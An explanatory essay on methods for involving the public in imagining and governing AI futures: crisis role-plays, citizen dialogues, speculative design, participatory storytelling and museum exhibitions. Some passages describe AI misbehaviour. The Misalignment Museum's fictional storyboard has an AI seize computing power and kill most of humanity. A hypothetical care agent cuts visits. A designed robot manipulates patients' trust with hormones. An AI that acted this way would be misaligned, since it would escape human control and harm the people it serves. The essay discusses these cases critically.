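The paper devotes much more space to the difficulties than to the 14 agents or where the experts placed them. Each workshop had new participants, so the people who had invented the agents never heard the experts discuss them. Schneiders and colleagues now favour keeping the same people throughout. Participants also didn't share an understanding of "agent" or even "AI". The researchers briefly introduced both terms, but they concede that they weren't objective, because they were computer scientists and chose the examples themselves.

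### Role-playing an AI race or crisis

In a role-play, participants take somebody else's job in a possible future and make decisions under pressure. In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to develop AI, teams play states or companies, such as China or Alphabet, and choose actions and negotiate in each round. The characters include elected officials, their AI advisers and the heads of technology firms, according to *Intelligence Rising* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

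Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that races made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these weren't always robust. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. This evidence comes from facilitators looking back on their own games. The rules made players competitors from the start, so the evidence is more useful for understanding how people behave in a race than for judging whether one will happen.

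The players are usually insiders. Intelligence Rising invites people for their background in developing or regulating AI, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides it shows to players. A similar exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, ran in April 2025 alongside a Washington symposium for government, industry, universities and think tanks. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) took the format to a festival audience, with speakers from Google DeepMind, a UK research funder and the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, but the session lasted only 40 minutes.

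Role-play can still produce findings that matter to the public. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model with equal abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

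The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on the threshold for a crisis beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Based on these findings, a consumer group could ask its government what the threshold is and who checks developers' claims. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws recommendations from 26 games about severe economic disruption caused by AI. A game on that subject would benefit from including some players who have lost a job.

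Giving professionals the parts of ordinary people is a poor substitute for inviting those people. *AI-Supported Participatory Workshops* (Tomitsch, Fredericks and colleagues, 2025) describes three three-hour role-plays in Australia, with 23, 9 and 12 participants. The first group imagined a place 40 years ahead, and the other two decided whether a fictional suburb should rebuild or move after a flood. None of the workshops concerned an AI crisis. Participants played characters, such as a mayor or a baker, that the researchers had invented from their own experience. They enjoyed it and added details to their characters. But one participant who thought the wetland should have the most important voice held back because the city planner they were playing wouldn't say so. Organisers therefore need to ask participants afterwards what they themselves think, which took 25 to 35 minutes in the two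 flood workshops.

### The Global AI Dialogues

Between July and December 2024, researchers held one-day dialogues with 284 members of the public in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. Each dialogue took six hours, or three and a half in Japan. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags described the procedure in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, presented at a workshop at CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers.

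One or two weeks before the workshop, participants received reading material that experts had checked. At the workshop they tried AI tools, then worked mostly in groups of four to seven on either generative AI or facial processing, which includes facial recognition. Each group chose a "what if" question, such as what would happen if the police adopted facial processing, and mapped the direct and indirect consequences. Cards based on academic research introduced risks they might have missed. Participants then voted on the most important consequences and identified who could influence those consequences. Finally, they described a desirable future and worked backwards to the measures it would need, a technique called backcasting.

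After the generative AI dialogues, between 96% and 100% of participants in each country thought the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain conditions. For facial processing, the range was 75% to 100%. More than nine in ten respondents on each topic wanted legally binding rules. The conditions matter because a company could quote the first figure without them. The participants were volunteers, and the organisers balanced them by age, gender and knowledge of AI but not by attitude to it.

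### A three-hour session worked through

The following session is invented, but it combines the futures workshop with story completion and the consequence maps and backcasting of the Global AI Dialogues. A county council will issue a new contract for home care in autumn 2027. It invites 24 people who receive care, look after a relative or work as carers. They sit at four tables of six, each with a facilitator and a note-taker. The question is:

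> How should home care in our county work in 2036, and what part, if any, should AI play in it?

| Time | Activity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Explain the contract; everyone writes down one hope and one worry | What must the council not get wrong? |
| 0:15–0:45 | Critique | What goes wrong with care visits now? |
| 0:45–1:15 | Imagination, by story completion | It is an ordinary Tuesday in 2036. Your care visit is due at nine. This morning … |
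| 1:15–1:25 | Break | |
| 1:25–1:55 | Consequences | If this happened every day, who would be better off and who worse? |
| 1:55–2:30 | Backcasting | What has to be in place by 2030? What must the council do in 2027? |
| 2:30–2:50 | Vote and written objections | Would you support this? If not, what would have to change? |
| 2:50–3:00 | Read the demands back | Is this what you meant? |

At one table, a woman complains that the times of her father's visits keep changing and nobody tells him. In her story, an AI agent notices that he slept badly, moves his visit from nine to ten and tells him why. The others like it. When the group discusses consequences, a carer points out that the same agent could also shorten visits whenever it judged that he was well, and that she would lose pay. Another participant says her mother tells everyone she's fine, even when she has fallen.

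By now the group has found something the council can control. It doesn't need to decide whether agents are good, because what worries people is who may cut a visit. The note-taker's record follows the idea from the complaint to the demand:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Complaint | "They change the rota and nobody tells Dad." |
| First idea | An agent moves the visit because he slept badly, and explains why |
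| Consequence | The agent could also shorten visits to save money |
| Needed by 2036 | Clients control changes to their own care |
| Needed by 2030 | The council publishes how many visits software has changed |
| Demand for 2027 | The new contract should forbid software from shortening or cancelling a visit unless the client, or a person they have chosen, agrees |
| Vote of all 24 | 17 for, 4 against, 3 undecided |
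| Objections | Two carers want an exception for emergencies; two relatives fear that providers will offer fewer flexible visits |
| Follow-up | A named participant asks the contracts manager for a reply by 1 June |

A contracts manager can accept this demand, reject it or add the emergency exception. The first and last rows are worth keeping even if the rest is lost, because the first preserves the participant's own words and the last lists the person to call.

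In a three-hour workshop, each table can probably develop only one idea fully, so the organiser should also keep the stories that nobody pursued.

### How these workshops go wrong

Participants often borrow their futures from science fiction. They are more likely to do so if the opening line asks for something awful, which is why the care example starts on an ordinary Tuesday. Strange ideas can still be useful, but a group has much more to discuss if the scenario includes people than if it is a robot uprising without any. *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (2026) describes a workshop in which people considered settling a conflict by erasing memories that humans shared with an AI agent. The exercise gave them named characters with routines and relationships, and one participant said they argued "in a very realistic manner". The proposal raised a serious question about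 whether people could hold an agent accountable if they also controlled what it remembered.

Participants sometimes imagine only small improvements to today's chatbots, such as a nicer voice. Trying current tools during the workshop helps beginners but probably makes this problem worse. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) sorts participants' descriptions into futures that contrast with present life and futures that extend it. A note-taker can do the same with two colours of sticker. If every idea extends present life by the halfway point, the facilitator can ask what people would do if the product, the company or the job no longer existed.

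*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop about how openly developers should share AI systems. When participants imagined the world ten years on, they broadly agreed on shared prosperity, human connection and democratic government. Their disagreements became much clearer once they had to propose actions. An organiser who runs out of time after the visions will therefore learn little about where participants disagree, so it is safer to cut the imagination phase short than to skip the discussion of actions.

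Facilitators can also choose a future in advance for participants to work on. In the Global AI Dialogues, groups picked from prepared topics, then planned measures if they thought the technology could be part of a desirable future. A group that wanted no facial recognition would also have had measures to plan, such as a ban.

Crisis games are especially prone to this risk because the organiser writes the crisis. In October, Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI companies were running their own war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that such planning treats catastrophe as inevitable and assumes the public will panic. The first objection goes a little far, because people can rehearse for a disaster without believing it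 will happen. The second is stronger, because a game played only by executives or officials is unlikely to test that assumption. One remedy is to offer several opening scenarios, including one in which people have decided not to use the AI system, and let participants rewrite them.

### Does avoiding consensus protect minority views?

Smith and colleagues chose not to seek agreement at their openness workshop, citing research showing that seeking consensus can suppress minority views and conflicts of interest. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them academics and a fifth from civil society. On the second day, groups of seven to nine imagined a future, planned actions and listed research questions.

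The results included proposals that contradicted each other. One action was a "safe harbor" to protect developers who release open models, while another was to hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. One group wrote both that openness should be compulsory and that systems should stay closed when this protects marginalised communities. The researchers identified four such tensions, including whether openness is valuable in itself or only for what it achieves. A single agreed statement would probably have replaced these tensions with a vague call for "balanced" rules.

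This doesn't establish that avoiding consensus protected anyone, because there was no comparison workshop that sought agreement. Smith and colleagues also say they initially designed the workshop expecting views to converge. They found the tensions mainly by comparing written proposals afterwards, since participants seldom disagreed openly. Some participants may never have had to answer the view that conflicted with theirs. The paper doesn't report how many people supported each position, so it isn't clear which views were in the minority.

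Tomitsch and colleagues offer some evidence that pressure to agree does harm. In their second workshop, a voice assistant called Sage pushed nine participants to decide about the flooded suburb. A researcher in another room read out its answers, which came mostly from ChatGPT. The participants reached a decision but later said they had felt coerced. The pressure came from a machine that they felt obliged to listen to politely, so a human facilitator might have caused less resentment.

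Officials can fairly reply that they can't write an unresolved tension into law. A ministry drafting a liability clause has to choose between the safe harbour and the liability regime, or find a compromise. If participants won't say which they prefer, the ministry will choose for them, and it may listen to whoever has the most lobbyists. Smith and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that companies benefit from unresolved tensions because they can find a respectable argument for almost any degree of openness.

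A group can rank proposals without agreeing on them. Suppose 24 participants in a care workshop each put three stickers on a list of eight demands, an average of nine stickers per demand. If four deaf participants each use one sticker to ask for text messages instead of phone calls, and nobody else does, that demand will rank near the bottom. The organiser can then ask, "Is there anything on this list you couldn't manage without?" All four name text messages. An official who sees both results can tell which demands are most popular and which ones the council can't leave out.

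If the workshop informs a decision with a deadline, the organiser should publish the ranking, the counts and the objections together. A campaign group that is still working out its agenda has less need of a ranking and may learn more from leaving the argument open. The facilitator should say at the start whether the workshop will end with a ranking or leave the argument open, so that participants don't spend the session looking for a compromise the organiser doesn't want.

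### What community groups can take away and reuse

A tenants' association can run most of these exercises with paper, pens and a room. It can follow HIIG's worksheet and then use ICJA's questions for a discussion, such as whether separating the problem from the utopia helped. It can replace the opening line of the care story with one about rent or repairs. It should also prepare a one-page explanation of any technical terms, since Smith and colleagues found advance reading critical when participants' expertise varied.

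Groups that don't want to start with a discussion can borrow methods from the arts. Leipzig University's *Creative AI Exploration and Imagination* (2025) describes a three-day meeting in September 2025 where researchers and artists shared their methods. In a game called The 2084 Protocol, players use data from smart-home devices to work out who caused a minor household dispute, and learn how much the devices reveal. Another project, Amai!, lets citizens propose AI projects and help decide which ones receive funding, so their ideas can be acted on much sooner than in most workshops. Other contributions used music, video or weaving. The organisers say the meeting showed that these methods are powerful and accessible, but they give no evaluation data and the participants were mostly specialists, so a community group would do well to test a method on a few members first.

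When somebody else runs the workshop, the group should ask for its own copy of the record before it agrees to take part. The copy should include photographs of the walls, the original wording of the ideas and the organiser's summary, with private details removed and permission to reuse the material. The care workers could then take their objection about emergencies to their union, and the relatives could bring the demand to a council meeting. They would also have the 1 June deadline in writing if the contracts manager hasn't replied by then.

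## Commissioning speculative design about AI

Participants in a futures workshop have to imagine what they are discussing. Speculative design gives people something to hold, read or sit in, and the discussion starts from that object. The object doesn't have to work, and it can be as cheap as a slip of paper.

Suppose a welfare-rights charity wants to know how claimants would feel about AI agents. It could go through these steps:

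1. Choose a change in technology. Agents become good enough to fill in forms and negotiate with offices.
2. Infer a changed habit or institution. The benefits office stops answering the phone and deals only with claimants' agents.
3. Make something that would exist there. A designer prints a receipt dated 2031: "Your agent has agreed that you will repay £12 a week. You have 24 hours to object."
4. Put it before people. A volunteer shows it to people in the waiting room of an advice centre.
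5. Record what they say. The volunteer asks what they would do next and writes down the answer word for word.

A speculative design might be a receipt for something an AI agent has agreed to, with 24 hours to object. Someone with no opinion about AI agents may have a strong one about the deadline. They may also ask who allowed the agent to agree, or what happens to people who don't have an agent. The receipt prompts these questions because the designer had to settle details that a general discussion can leave vague. Choosing these details also gives the designer a lot of influence, since a receipt allowing 30 days to object would start a different conversation.

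### Dunne and Raby's account, and design fiction

In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) use possible futures to examine the present and to discuss which futures people want. They consider it pointless to predict the future of technology. Their scenarios usually begin with a "what if" question. The science has to be possible, and a believable series of events, even an invented one, has to lead from today to the scenario.

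Dunne and Raby adapted a diagram by the futurologist Stuart Candy that sorts futures by likelihood. Probable futures will happen unless there is an upheaval such as a war, and most designers work on these. Plausible futures could happen, and possible ones include anything that can be reached from the present. Preferable futures overlap with the probable and the plausible, but people disagree about what is preferable. Dunne and Raby think government and industry currently decide this, while the public has a limited role as voters and consumers.

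From 2002, Dunne and Raby gave students at the Royal College of Art a brief on biotechnology that didn't start with a problem to solve. Students chose an area of research, imagined what issues might arise once it left the laboratory, and expressed them in a design. One example in Dunne and Raby's book is a set of 2011 drawings by Kevin Grennan of robots with artificial glands, including a surgical robot that sprays patients with a hormone to win their trust. Most people would find this repulsive, but Dunne and Raby point out that supermarkets already use the smell of fresh bread to sell more.

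Their *Critical Design FAQ* recommends staying close to everyday life, because people dismiss an object as art if it is too strange and accept it without thinking if it is too normal. The *FAQ* also says viewers should wonder whether the object is real. This is risky in public engagement, because a claimant who believes for even a minute that she owes £12 a week may not want to discuss the design afterwards. Grennan's drawings make their point even though they are obviously fictional. The charity should put the date in large type and have the volunteer explain the receipt before handing it over.

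The novelist Bruce Sterling defined design fiction, in Slate's *Bruce Sterling on design fictions* (2012), as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". "Diegetic" means belonging to the world of a story, like a phone that characters use in a film. In a longer extract in *The future will be boring. TBD* (2016), he adds that the aim is to make people concentrate on possible objects and services instead of entire worlds or geopolitical strategies. The idea draws a good deal on cinema. Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009) presents an essay that began as a journal article and grew beyond it as the author's thinking turned to film and fan culture.

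Dunne and Raby say designers shouldn't define futures for everyone else. But they suggest working with experts, such as ethicists, political scientists and economists, to create the futures that the public then debates. In the steps above, the public would first take part at step four.

### Model Machines

Google DeepMind's 2023 exhibition with the London college Central Saint Martins followed the same order. Students on the Material Futures master's course worked with the company's researchers and had nine weeks to research a future use of AI and build a prototype that visitors could experience. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Machines*, the project started from two questions: how people might experience a future shaped by AI, and what good the technology could do for them. The second question mentions only benefits, though students could still have criticised AI.

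The college's article, *In AI we trust* (Cooper, 2023), counts twelve projects and interviews the designers of three:

- PERL_AI, a menopause companion, collects a woman's health data for research and stores it in a "pearl" that she can pass on to her daughters.
- MindWave measures the heartbeat, skin conductivity and brain activity of somebody with a phobia, and sends signals through earphones to calm them.
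- Airdrop AI is a 3D printer dropped into a war zone, where it uses phone scans of injured limbs to make simple prostheses.

Other projects included an AI-powered confessional booth and a tree-to-human translator.

PERL_AI is a good example of inferring a changed habit, because the pearl is an heirloom and so involves a second generation. A daughter who inherits it might not want to know what it contains, but an insurer might be eager to find out. The designers themselves raised concerns about the privacy of medical data and the lack of research on menopause.

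Judging by the three projects in the interviews, Model Machines was closer to product design for products that don't exist yet than to critical design. Cooper describes the projects as solutions to complex challenges. Dunne and Raby class problem-solving as "affirmative" design and problem-finding as "critical" design, which they developed because they objected to the assumption that technology is always good and can solve anything. MindWave's designers recognised the danger of a device that reads people's brains, but dealt with it by letting only the user, or a doctor the user approves, download the data. A critical version might have been a letter from an employer who had obtained the readings.

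A company can get this result without censoring anyone. Dunne and Raby observe that when a company opens its laboratory to a designer, it feels "almost treacherous" to look for harmful uses of its research. There is no sign that Google DeepMind told the students to be positive, but the college's interviewer told each pair that the exhibition showed AI could serve the public good, and then asked why this was important.

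Google DeepMind drew four conclusions, and all of them go further than what the project recorded.

| Google DeepMind's conclusion | What happened |
|---|---|
| The projects show how young designers and "non-techy people" think | Students on one master's course, which already combined science, technology and design, produced twelve projects |
| Designers will play an integral role in developing AI | Designers took part, but nobody compared their ideas with those of nurses, patients or engineers |
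| The exhibition showed countless creative uses for AI that are missing from the public imagination | Twelve ideas became prototypes, but nobody reported asking the public what it already imagined |
| The exhibition engaged leaders and the public in a conversation about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) | The exhibition ran until 20 April 2023, but neither the company nor the college reports what any visitor said |

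The last conclusion is also odd because the projects described have little to do with general intelligence. A student beside the confessional booth could have asked visitors what they would refuse to tell it and written down their answers, which would have given the company some evidence of a conversation.

### Letting participants write and draw the future

Participants can also do the designing themselves. For *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) ran two 90-minute online workshops with 10 Black Americans aged 18 to 34, who each received a $50 voucher. The facilitator asked for stories about a world in which AI and society coexist harmoniously. Different participants wrote the introduction, climax and conclusion of each story, and the person writing the conclusion couldn't see the introduction. The method, called Exquisite Tellings, adapts a Surrealist drawing game in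 which players can't see all of one another's work.

In the stories, however, the AI kept breaking down. An assistant cooked the wrong meals and mixed up a student's meetings, so the student bought a paper calendar and turned to neighbours for help. A woman's translation glasses couldn't handle another character's tone and accent. In other stories, authorities forced people to have AI implanted in their brains. Basoah and colleagues use the term "hopeful failure" for the pattern of characters rediscovering their own abilities when the technology fails.

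This is a reasonable interpretation, and the researchers invited participants to comment on it. But a story with a climax needs something to go wrong, and in a story about AI the obvious thing to go wrong is the AI. One participant remarked that few films about technology are entirely positive. The story about the glasses is stronger evidence of a real concern, because a participant connected it with people not understanding her dialect. However, an earlier session had covered AI writing tools and dialect, so the subject was fresh in participants' minds.

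Stories from the same workshop also resembled one another. The first group wrote about watches and assistants, and the second about a centaur, a vampire and a cat. The researchers welcome this as shared imagination. But it also means that stories from one workshop aren't independent of each other, which matters to an organiser counting how often a concern comes up.

Image generators let people who can't draw see their ideas. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* studied 31 participants, from primary-school children to people over 60, at a Japanese science museum in September 2025. Eight groups considered how cities might use digital signs. Each group chose a setting, wrote down ideas and discussed a ready-made image. The facilitator then turned the discussion into instructions for an image generator, and the group discussed the new picture.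 Each group did this two to four times.

In one group, several people wanted signs to help after disasters, for example by giving news of missing people and relief supplies. The facilitator included this in the instructions, but the picture mostly showed roads, and the group went on to discuss traffic lanes. One participant asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" and made no further recorded contribution. Across the groups, participants gave more sustained attention to the city's appearance and layout than to what the signs were for or how they would get power, and some concerns dropped out of the discussion without anyone rejecting them.

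The images also helped people change their minds. Another group had suggested putting displays on bridges, roads and guardrails. When its members saw all the displays in one picture, they found the city exhausting and artificial. One said they wouldn't want to go there, and another suggested removing physical signs and showing each person only the information they wanted. A written list of the same proposals might not have provoked this reaction.

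The study had no groups working without images, so some of the drift might have happened anyway. The lead researcher, who also led the analysis, had suspected during the workshop that the pictures were narrowing the discussion. The paper discloses this and describes a search for counterexamples. A facilitator can reduce the problem by keeping every proposal on a wall and asking, after each new image, which proposals it leaves out.

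### Building a model of an argument

Participants can also make a model of a dispute instead of a future product. In *The Shape-Shifter* (2026), Gobbo, Marres and colleagues describe a London workshop in March 2023 with 35 people from universities, government, industry, campaign groups and the arts. The researchers wanted to know how to get from "the AI controversies we currently have" to the ones society needs. Each table of five to seven people took one dispute. One was the racial bias that journalists found in COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Another was the sharing of British hospital data with DeepMind.

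Participants judged their dispute on five indicators. The researchers labelled the ends of each scale but deliberately left the definitions loose. The questions below are plain-English versions of the indicators.

| Indicator | What participants judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How serious is the matter? | Minor issues to major harms |
| Participation | Who takes part in the dispute? | Experts to the public |
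| Situatedness | Where does it belong? | Local to global |
| Power | How many people or bodies are responsible? | Few to many |
| Solvability | How hard is it to resolve? | Easy to hard |

For each indicator, participants cut a strip of cardboard to a length that showed their view, wrote their reason on it and stacked it on a nail. The group at the table then agreed on a length and cut a thicker strip. Finally, they modelled a better version of the dispute in plasticine and labelled it with small flags.

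The groups at all five tables judged that a few actors held most of the power. Most groups placed their dispute at both ends of the local-to-global scale, and one bent its strip into a horseshoe to show this. The COMPAS group cut up its participation strip to represent people's exclusion, and compared its finished tower to the statues that Black Lives Matter protesters had pulled down.

Gobbo and colleagues treat these departures from the instructions as a way of questioning the dispute or the method. Some, such as the horseshoe, clearly were, but others may have happened just because people enjoyed using scissors. The agreement about power is also less striking than it sounds, because the researchers recruited people who had already answered their consultation on AI and society, and made power one of the five things participants were asked to judge.

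The exercise would suit a coalition of charities that disagree about what is wrong with a system. Participants have to give a reason for every strip, and a short strip next to a long one shows where they disagree. The exercise is less suitable for people new to the subject. The London participants had expertise in AI and society and received a dossier on each dispute a week in advance.

### What participation can and can't fix

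Professional designers see the future from a fairly privileged position, and the objects they make reflect what surprises people like them. Basoah and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having participants do the writing. The facilitator was also a Black American, which made it easier to discuss experiences without explaining them first. But eight of the ten participants had a bachelor's degree, all had used AI tools, and the researchers wrote the prompt, which told participants to imagine harmony.

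The futures that designers present as warnings may already be normal for poorer people or those facing discrimination. Visitors to a London gallery can treat an emergency prosthetic limb as a thought experiment, but people in war zones need one now. People whose speech today's software recognises poorly will find little futuristic about the failing glasses. Participants can point this out, but only if the organiser has invited people with such experience and is willing to drop the future setting.

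The AI in the Street programme looks at AI already present in public places. *AI in the street* (Davies, 2026) reports that the programme's researchers found people mostly meet AI through proxies rather than directly. An organiser could likewise ask residents what they have already noticed before inventing anything. This will probably produce complaints about existing systems, which may be more urgent than questions about the future but won't help a ministry decide what to do about much more capable AI.

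Speculative objects usually end up in galleries, whose visitors have chosen to be there. Designers at Lancaster University put *Future Mundane*, a fictional future of AI and data, in a caravan so they could discuss it with varied audiences. Moving the object helps, but someone still has to choose where it goes. Workshops don't necessarily reach a broader public either. At the Japanese museum, 27 of the 31 participants were already interested in science and technology. A workshop also involves far fewer people than even a quiet exhibition, so it gives a few people more influence but does little to increase the size of the audience.

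A provocative object may also have no practical effect. *Engaging the public in technological futures*, a study of how people see the future of technology in particular places, used a longer process. Participants made speculative prototypes in two workshops, which were followed by two public exhibitions and a workshop with policymakers. The researchers concluded that the approach could bring together many different views of technology in a place, and they discuss "potential applications" in policymaking. The process at least put the prototypes in front of policymakers, whereas Model Machines did so only loosely, by engaging "industry leaders".

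Other projects have ended with a text. *AI in the Street* produced a policy paper, which its team took to a workshop. The project's *What can AI learn from the street?* reports a speaker's warning that making AI invisible in public places may cause mistrust. Participants also discussed how streets combine public and private land with different data rules, which residents often don't know. *Articulating uncertain AI futures of artistic practice* describes a pilot in which artists turned their speculation into a public manifesto. Nobody has to reply to either kind of text, but a policy paper is probably more useful than a manifesto because an official can identify the rule it proposes to change.

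Sponsors can use speculative work to promote themselves. Google DeepMind commissioned artworks for a project called Visualising AI, and It's Nice That's *What does AI look like?* says the project "demystifies" the technology. Demystifying AI is useful when people misunderstand it, but less useful when they understand it and object. Some artists keep more distance from the people whose work they examine. Dunne and Raby cite Eduardo Kac and Natalie Jeremijenko, who use scientists as advisers instead of creative partners and so remain free to set their own agenda.

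Participation doesn't remove a sponsor's influence. The researchers who ran the Japanese workshop mostly worked at the telecoms company NTT and were studying digital signs. One participant asked whether they were supposed to imagine a city that used signage, and they were. One group still rejected a city full of signs, and the researchers published its reasons. An independent organisation should look for the same willingness to publish criticism before it accepts a company's money.

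Student programmes can also make room for criticism. At Tate's London galleries, 40 students on a month-long residency used generative AI to reinterpret the museum's collections, then discussed their work with visitors at a public showcase, according to Goldsmiths' *Students showcase art generated in collaboration with AI at Tate Modern*. In an article about a programme at Tate, Leverton asked how the artists obtained their data, given that AI developers had taken text without consent, and whether artists should follow the same standards as corporations. Those questions are much more likely to produce disagreement than the ones the college put to the Model Machines students.

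### What a civil society group needs

To commission speculative design, a group needs a question it can't answer by asking people directly, but it doesn't need a gallery or a technology company. The welfare-rights charity should run a survey if it wants to know whether claimants have smartphones. A speculative object may help if it wants to know what claimants would expect from an agent that negotiates for them, because few have ever used one.

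The project also needs people who would live with the change, and it should pay them to help from step two onwards. Claimants know what happens when a letter arrives on a Friday afternoon. They should be able to reject the designer's idea, including the assumption that the benefits office will use agents at all. An adviser who understands current AI can check that the scenario is possible, but shouldn't work for a company that sells agents.

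The charity could give the designer a brief like this:

> It is 2031. Some claimants have AI agents that deal with the benefits office, and others do not. Work with five claimants to make one ordinary item that somebody in this world would handle, showing a decision that affects that person. Do not tell people whether the change is good or bad. Mark the item clearly as fictional.

Nine weeks is enough for something this small. The group could spend two weeks listening to claimants, three making rough versions, one testing them on people who haven't seen them, and three showing the final item. A paper receipt costs almost nothing to print, so most of the budget can pay for people's time. If the group uses an image generator, it should compare each picture with the claimants' original ideas before anyone becomes attached to it.

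Any agreement with a sponsor should let the group copy and alter the item as well as publish the responses. The group should also decide in advance what to record:

| Record | Question |
|---|---|
| First reaction, word for word | What do you think this is? |
| Likely action | What would you do if you received it? |
| Missing information | What would you need to know first? |
| Change | What would you alter, if you would allow it at all? |
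| Circumstances, if the person agrees to give them | Have you had to repay benefits before? |

Suppose the volunteer shows the receipt to 40 people and 31 say they would phone the benefits office, where, in the scenario, nobody answers. The charity can't claim that 78% of claimants would do the same, because it asked only people in one waiting room. But it has found a use for the phone line that people planning for AI agents could easily overlook, and it can show the receipt and the 31 answers to the official who is deciding whether to keep the line open.

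## Making an exhibition about AI

An exhibition can put an object like the benefits receipt in front of tens of thousands of people instead of forty. Most will spend a minute or two on it, and the museum won't know what they thought unless it asks. *Designing and Evaluating Museum Exhibit Prototypes to Foster Middle Schoolers' AI Literacy* (Darabipourshiraz, Rollins and colleagues, 2026) notes that museum visitors interact briefly, with other people and on their own terms, so activities that teach people about AI at a summer camp won't necessarily work in a gallery. Exhibition makers also have to decide nearly everything before anyone arrives, whereas a workshop facilitator can go back over something a group has missed.

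### Explaining today's systems or staging a future

Science museums have mostly used exhibitions to explain what AI is, forecast its potential and explore its social effects, according to the American Alliance of Museums' *Beyond the IT Office* (2025). Art and culture museums have more often used AI to start conversations about what it means to be human.

Adventures in AI, at the Exploratorium in San Francisco, explained how AI works through more than 30 interactive exhibits on subjects such as neural networks, data bias, and word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model). At an exhibit called This or That, visitors took pictures, saw where the AI placed each one on a spectrum, and could review a log of earlier results. The advantage of this approach is that visitors can check what the museum tells them. For example, a girl who suspects that the AI is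 reacting to her red coat can take another picture without it.

The Misalignment Museum opened in the same city in 2023. Its name refers to AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. The museum's story is set in a future where an AI has killed most of humanity, regretted it and built a memorial with the tagline "sorry for killing most of humanity". The curator, Audrey Kim, says in Euronews' *'Sorry for killing most of humanity'* that discussion of AI safety had stayed within "niche intellectual circles on Twitter" and had seldom been accessible to the public. In the museum, a machine running the language model GPT-3 wrote spiteful picture-poems about humanity in cursive script. Visitors could also listen to an endless fake conversation between the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the film director Werner Herzog.

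An early storyboard divided the catastrophe into 19 steps. Companies ignore the first warnings, politicians act too slowly, the AI seizes computing power, and eventually it apologises. The fake conversation lets visitors hear that software can imitate a voice, but no exhibit can demonstrate that an AI would seize computing power. The subject is still worth including, because a museum that showed only what it could demonstrate would have to ignore the most serious predictions about AI. The museum could label which steps have already happened, which ones researchers disagree about and which ones the curators invented. The AI's apology would be labelled as invented, because many people who fear this kind of disaster doubt that a more intelligent system would also become kinder.

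The apology creates another difficulty for public engagement, because the story is over by the time the visitor arrives. A visitor could do something only about the early part, when politicians fail to act.

Between 2022 and 2024, The New Real, an art and AI programme in Edinburgh, ran pavilions that showed art alongside technology demonstrations and research activities, and "salons" with talks and workshops. The first pavilion had works by Inés Cámara Leret, Adam Harvey and Keziah MacNeill, and dealt with subjects such as the energy that computing uses. Visitors could meet some of the people who had made the works, and question or criticise a piece in person. But The New Real describes the salons mainly as gatherings of artists, curators and scientists, so casual visitors to the pavilions may not have taken part in them.

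Explanations of present AI systems go out of date quickly. The Cranbrook Institute of Science in Michigan is showing *Artificial Intelligence: Your Mind & The Machine* until May 2027. *AI Uncovered at the Cranbrook Institute of Science* (Hobbs, 2026) describes a display that mixes pictures of chihuahuas and blueberry muffins as an example of things people can tell apart but AI confuses. The leading AI models can now usually tell them apart. A label that gave the date of the mistake would stay true and show visitors how fast the technology has changed.

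### Choosing the story

Curators generally know the clichés about AI and want to avoid them. In *Negotiation of dominant AI narratives in museum exhibitions*, Maksimova (2024) studied nine exhibitions in German museums in 2022 and 2023, using exhibition materials and interviews with the curatorial teams. The curators were critical of the usual stories and tried to present AI more realistically. According to the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, the German institute behind the research, they pointed out AI's risks and effects on society, and showed mundane uses to make it less intimidating.

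Some of these efforts succeeded, but familiar images kept appearing. Some curators found they couldn't avoid these images as planned. Others didn't examine the ones that remained, or thought they didn't matter.

Maksimova explains why exhibitions about AI use robots in a conference paper, *Orange walls, "Hollywood AI", and a robot vacuum cleaner* (2024). An exhibition needs physical material, interactive exhibits and objects that people recognise, and must hold the attention of visitors who can walk away at any moment. A robot meets all these needs. A curator may want to explain that most AI is unremarkable office software, but visitors stop for the robot, so the explanation ends up on a label next to it.

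Maksimova gives a convincing account of how exhibitions get made, but it covers displays and curators, so it doesn't establish what visitors took from them. A visitor could enjoy the robot, read the label and go home with a sensible idea of AI. The museums had also probably planned several of these shows before ChatGPT became popular, and visitors who use a chatbot every day may need less help to see that AI isn't a humanoid robot.

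A curator can still easily test for the problem before the opening by asking a few people to walk through without reading any labels and say what they think the exhibition is about. If they say "robots taking over", the curator will have to rely heavily on the labels to correct that impression.

A museum can also avoid choosing one story about the future. *New Humans: Memories of the Future*, which reopened the New Museum in New York in 2026, fills the building with about 700 works on how technology changes people. In *Me robot, you humane?*, Ginsberg (2026) finds that the exhibition shows no preference for any one vision of the future, and considers this honest because nobody knows what will happen. But Ginsberg also finds it more excited than fearful, an effect of the layout that the curators may not have intended. For example, Albert Robida's nineteenth-century drawings of flying machines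 must once have been satirical, but they looked merely enthusiastic beside a bright hall full of robots.

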